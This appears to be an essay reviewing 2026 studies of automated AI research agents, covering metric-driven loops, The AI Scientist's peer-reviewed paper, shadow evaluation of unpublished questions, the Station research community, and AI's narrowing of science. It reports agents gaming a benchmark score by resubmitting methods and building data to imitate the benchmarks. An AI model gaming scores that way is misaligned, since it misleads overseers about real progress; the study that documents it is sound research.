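*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that a loop driven by a metric can make improvements that carry over. In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safety training. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, starting from a survey of published methods and sharing their code and results on a forum. For each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score.

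The score was the geometric mean of results on three to five benchmarks. If a method closed 60% of the gap to a perfect result on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't raise its score by exploiting one benchmark alone. The program also rejected methods that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

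For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved behaviour on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not generalise. Each loop in *Beneath the Diff* had a single in-loop metric, so the choice of metric may explain part of the difference.

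Agents could game even this score. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 monitored attempts for cheating. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, and others built training data to imitate the benchmarks.

A language model sorted the agents' methods into families from the published literature to measure their variety. The spread across families stayed roughly flat, with a slight decline, while scores kept rising, and the agents did not get better results on problems where they explored more widely. This may not contradict the finding that loops narrow badly, because the agents tried only about 150 scored methods per problem, or roughly 30 each, and the pretraining loop was still proposing a broad mix of edits after 30 iterations. Each attempt also began with a blank conversation and a new literature search, which may have kept the agents from repeating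 themselves. The families are also broad, so repetition within one of them would not show up.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

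Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The agents could learn from each result and try again, while the people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, which inflates it. The comparison shows that a cheap search with many attempts, at about $4 per hour for an agent, can beat a single attempt by an expert at $150 per hour, but not that the agents had better ideas to begin with.

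In a further test, 30 runs each started from one of the human ideas, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The agents did no better when a person chose their first idea, but all of them had read the same survey of human research, so those choosing their own direction could also draw on human ideas.

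## Automated research without a score to climb

Many research questions have no score to guide an automated research loop. Someone who asks whether a network plans before it acts can run hundreds of experiments, but has to judge which intermediate results are worth pursuing.

Research questions without a score are a more direct test of the stepping-stone view than benchmarks are. If objectives are the main obstacle, as Stanley and Lehman argue, removing the metric should help an agent because the metric can no longer mislead it. But the agent also loses the signal it used to identify failed ideas, so its success depends on its own judgment and on how long it pursues an idea before giving up.

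### A paper that passed peer review

The AI Scientist carries out a machine learning project from the idea to the written paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) described it in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature* in March. The system keeps a growing archive of ideas and discards any that closely resemble published work. A version of the same paper with fuller methods, *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), explains that one mode creates new ideas by varying those in the archive. The language model also scores its own ideas for interestingness, novelty and feasibility.

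The experiments are less varied than the ideas. They run in four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. Within a stage, the system branches out from several experiments at once, but at the end a language model picks the most promising result, and the next stage starts from that one alone. This would discard an odd result that looked unpromising at the time.

The researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that AI had written some of the 43 submissions, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned from the start.

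The workshop accepted 70% of submissions. If three papers each have a 70% chance of acceptance, at least one gets in 97% of the time, so one success in three is a modest result. The team's own reviewers thought none of the papers was good enough for the main conference.

People had also picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Lu and colleagues point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. But when there is no score, the skill that matters is deciding which work deserves to continue, and here people supplied part of it. The system's automated reviewer would have been a poor replacement. It accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected. In an earlier study of another conference, the figure for human reviewers was 17%.

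### Two questions from unpublished papers

Peer review has other weaknesses as a test of automated research. AI-generated papers cost little to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. A reviewer who has only a few hours for a paper may also miss that a finding is wrong or trivial.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a method it calls shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the researchers who wrote that paper review the agent's answer. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

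They used two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference in 2026. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables, and how to detect when new data differ from the data such a model is suited to. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, rented GPUs and web access.

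The authors rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. But the agents handled the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. People stepped in only to patch a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

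The reviewers also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents first ran into trouble when they had to decide which of these hypotheses to keep.

### Giving up on the ambitious ideas

Both agents abandoned their most ambitious targets within ten hours. On the personas question, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods. It tested the first method quickly, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours without trying the other two. On the data question, the agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then switched to arguing that no such detector could exist, although it had more than 100 hours left. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

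The tests behind these decisions were small and used artificial or hand-picked data. Suppose that two of six approaches work, that a quick test detects a working approach 30% of the time, and that the agent drops any approach that fails once. The agent will miss both working approaches 49% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues observed that the agents always started with their most ambitious hypothesis, so a series of weak tests left them with the least interesting hypothesis.

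Nobody had given the agents a metric, but they treated the result of a quick test as one. The result misled them, just as a small experiment misleads a researcher about a method that works only at scale.

The agents made many local corrections but never restarted the project. An AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds of revision. It made many of the objections that the human reviewers later raised, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have launched subagents with no knowledge of the failed approaches, but rarely did so to make a fresh start. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

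The assignment may partly explain this, since it required a paper and didn't let an agent report that it had found nothing worth publishing. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a finding look better, and the agent working on the personas question ran a comparison that overturned its own main claim.

Exploring for longer did not solve the problem either. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex program. The agent spent most of its time going through different hypotheses and started scaling up a candidate only after using most of its credit, which ran out after just over two days. The agent had found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but its experiments were still too small and its paper contained no new contribution.

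Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. They also had months to work on questions that the agents had to answer in days, although they objected mostly to the choice of experiments, not the number. AI as Normal Technology, which two of the researchers publish, acknowledges that they are known for their position on self-improving AI and that this could have influenced the study. Their paper describes that position as doubt that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team included people with other views, who disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions.

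### Making agents persist

One remedy for agents that give up too soon is to forbid them from giving up. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, did roughly this in Station, a simulated research community. Six agents, running on models from three companies, choose their own directions, run experiments, publish papers in a shared archive and read each other's work. A run lasts 300 ticks, and each agent takes one turn per tick.

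Station is close to what Clune, who also worked on The AI Scientist, hopes will come next. In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), he imagines communities of AI agents that endlessly build on earlier discoveries.

Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep the agents on course:

- **Supervisor.** One agent stops doing research and holds the others to their plans. Each of them proposes a direction and commits to it for at least 60 ticks, and the Supervisor refuses almost every request to switch. It may not suggest directions of its own.
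- **Meta Reflection.** Every 50 ticks, each agent has to review its own work in the role of an outside human expert. GPT-5.5 writes these reviews, whichever model the agent normally uses.

Du and Chung tested the system on the research questions of three papers that ICLR had selected for talks, withholding the papers' findings and switching off web access. They had split each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items beforehand, and an item counted as recovered only if the final report stated it and supported it with evidence. GPT-5.5 graded the reports. An author of one of the papers checked 66 of its judgments without knowing which system had written which report, and agreed with 64.

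The table compares Station with two other systems. AI Scientist-v2 is the version of The AI Scientist that writes its code from scratch. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, a lead agent delegates work to other agents. The table gives a range for AI Scientist-v2 because Du and Chung ran it with three language models.

| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
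| Does a game-playing network form internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do networks with a memory represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Each figure is an average over three runs. The other systems had at least as much time for experiments as Station. They could also reason at length in text, and AI Scientist-v2 usually wrote more than Station.

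Du and Chung then removed both mechanisms and repeated the planning question. The share of findings recovered fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project length fell from 67.0 ticks to 55.5. The loss was especially clear for findings that depended on earlier ones. To show that a network uses a plan, a researcher has to find where the network represents it, and then change that representation to see whether the network behaves differently. Without the two mechanisms, the agents tended to keep looking for representations instead of going on to change them.

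This is surprising if variety is what agents mainly lack. The stripped-down Station had the same mix of models and more freedom to change direction, yet it did worse. The result is still compatible with the story of Stanley's car, which he found by dropping his original aim, because a stepping stone helps only if the search continues from it. If POET had abandoned any course after a few falls, its kneeling walker would never have learned to stand up.

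The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of persistence, however. Du and Chung removed both mechanisms together, and Meta Reflection does more than encourage agents to carry on. Some of its prompts ask agents whether their ideas are new, or whether they are stuck on a futile method. One agent had been studying how the game-playing network keeps track of walls. After a reflection, it applied the same method to the boxes the network has to push, which were much more relevant to planning. The benefit may therefore have come partly from agents choosing better ideas to pursue.

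The two mechanisms also account for only about a third of Station's lead over the best alternative system on this question. Even without them, Station recovered three times as many findings as that system. The shared archive and the mixture of models could both have contributed, but Du and Chung do not claim to know which features mattered.

### What rediscovery leaves open

Du and Chung's test has the same limitation as the attempts to re-evolve Picbreeder's skull, because in both cases people chose the targets after somebody had reached them. An agent that left its assigned question for a better one would get no credit for what it found. The test therefore probably favours persistence, and a rule that raises the score on it could still make a research community miss more valuable directions.

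People had also done much of the work of finding a direction. They supplied questions that had already led to highly rated papers and, for two of the three questions, trained networks to study. Station did worst on the third, where agents had to train the networks themselves and so had more choices to make.

Some of the findings may have been in the models' training data, since the planning paper appeared in April 2025 and some of the models were trained on later material. Du and Chung doubt that this explains the results, because the other systems used the same or similar models and recovered much less.

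The best evidence on new directions comes from one of the planning paper's authors, who rated 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5 and commented that they concentrated on minor details. The other six scored at least 3. These ratings reflect one person's taste, and that person had already chosen a different way to study the question. A search that collects stepping stones can still work with many dull proposals for each good one, but only if it has a way to identify the good ones.

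Station also made most of its progress early. After 100 ticks it had recovered 61.2% of the findings on average, and another 200 ticks raised this to only 62.7%, even though discoveries accumulated in a shared archive. The agents may have made discoveries in that time that were not on the lists. But more than a third of the listed findings were still missing, including that the game-playing network plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets at the same time.

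For two further questions, Du and Chung had no particular paper in mind and looked through the agents' reports for anything interesting. One question concerned subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait, such as a preference for cats, from number sequences written by another model. The agents found that the trait did not transfer when a large set of added weights was trained throughout the network, but did when only the early layers were trained. When Du and Chung followed this up, the model chose cats in 30% of its answers after early-layer training, compared with 4% after training all the layers. The effect also appeared for four other animals, and Du and Chung believe the finding is new.

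The other question was how to stop models that interpret images from describing things that aren't there. The agents proposed weakening the output of two late layers, which raised one model's correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. On 1,000 new examples, the same change raised that model's accuracy only from 88.4% to 89.2%, although another model gained 12.7 percentage points. The idea was sound, but the small test had greatly exaggerated its benefit for the original model.

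These two cases show that agents can find something new without a metric, but not how often they do, because people selected the findings from a single run on each question.

### Looking where the light is

The streetlight effect is researchers' preference for questions that are easy to study over questions that matter more. The name comes from an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because he can see better there, although he dropped them somewhere else.

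On the question about networks with a memory, Du and Chung saw the agents drift towards a part of the task that offered a score, although the task itself had none. The original paper explained how such networks represent and forget information, but the agents often tried to improve the networks' memory instead, which gave them a clear number to work on. In a research loop, people choose the score that narrows the search, whereas here the agents found one themselves. Station recovered 53.7% of the findings about how networks divide a limited memory between storing more items and storing them for longer, but only 7.4% of those about how the more complex, nonlinear networks forget.

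Human scientists who use AI may do something similar. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI, and the model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

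Hao and colleagues then converted papers into lists of numbers that represent their topics, drew batches of AI papers and of other papers, and measured how wide a range each batch covered. The range was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to engage with one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. They interpret this as many people working separately on the same popular problems.

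Individual scientists had good reasons to use AI. Those who did published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues examined why AI was used more in some topics than in others. The amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal, with more use of AI where data were plentiful, whereas funding and a topic's earlier impact made almost no difference.

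It is much harder to show that AI caused the narrowing. A scientist may choose both a topic and AI methods because a large dataset is available, and would have worked on the same topic without AI. Papers that share any one method would also probably cover less ground than papers that use all the others. Since AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, a narrower range among them doesn't mean science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63%. One result suggests the opposite effect, because the papers that followed from a single AI paper covered slightly more ground than those that followed from a non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause.

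Their study is only indirect evidence about automated researchers, because most of the AI in it was conventional machine learning that people used as a tool, and the study excluded computer science. In machine learning, the counterpart of plentiful data is probably an automatic score. AI as Normal Technology predicts rapid near-term progress on work that has one, such as making existing systems faster and cheaper to run. If agents make that work much cheaper while open questions stay as expensive to study as before, laboratories will have a reason to shift effort towards it, even if they consider the open questions more important.
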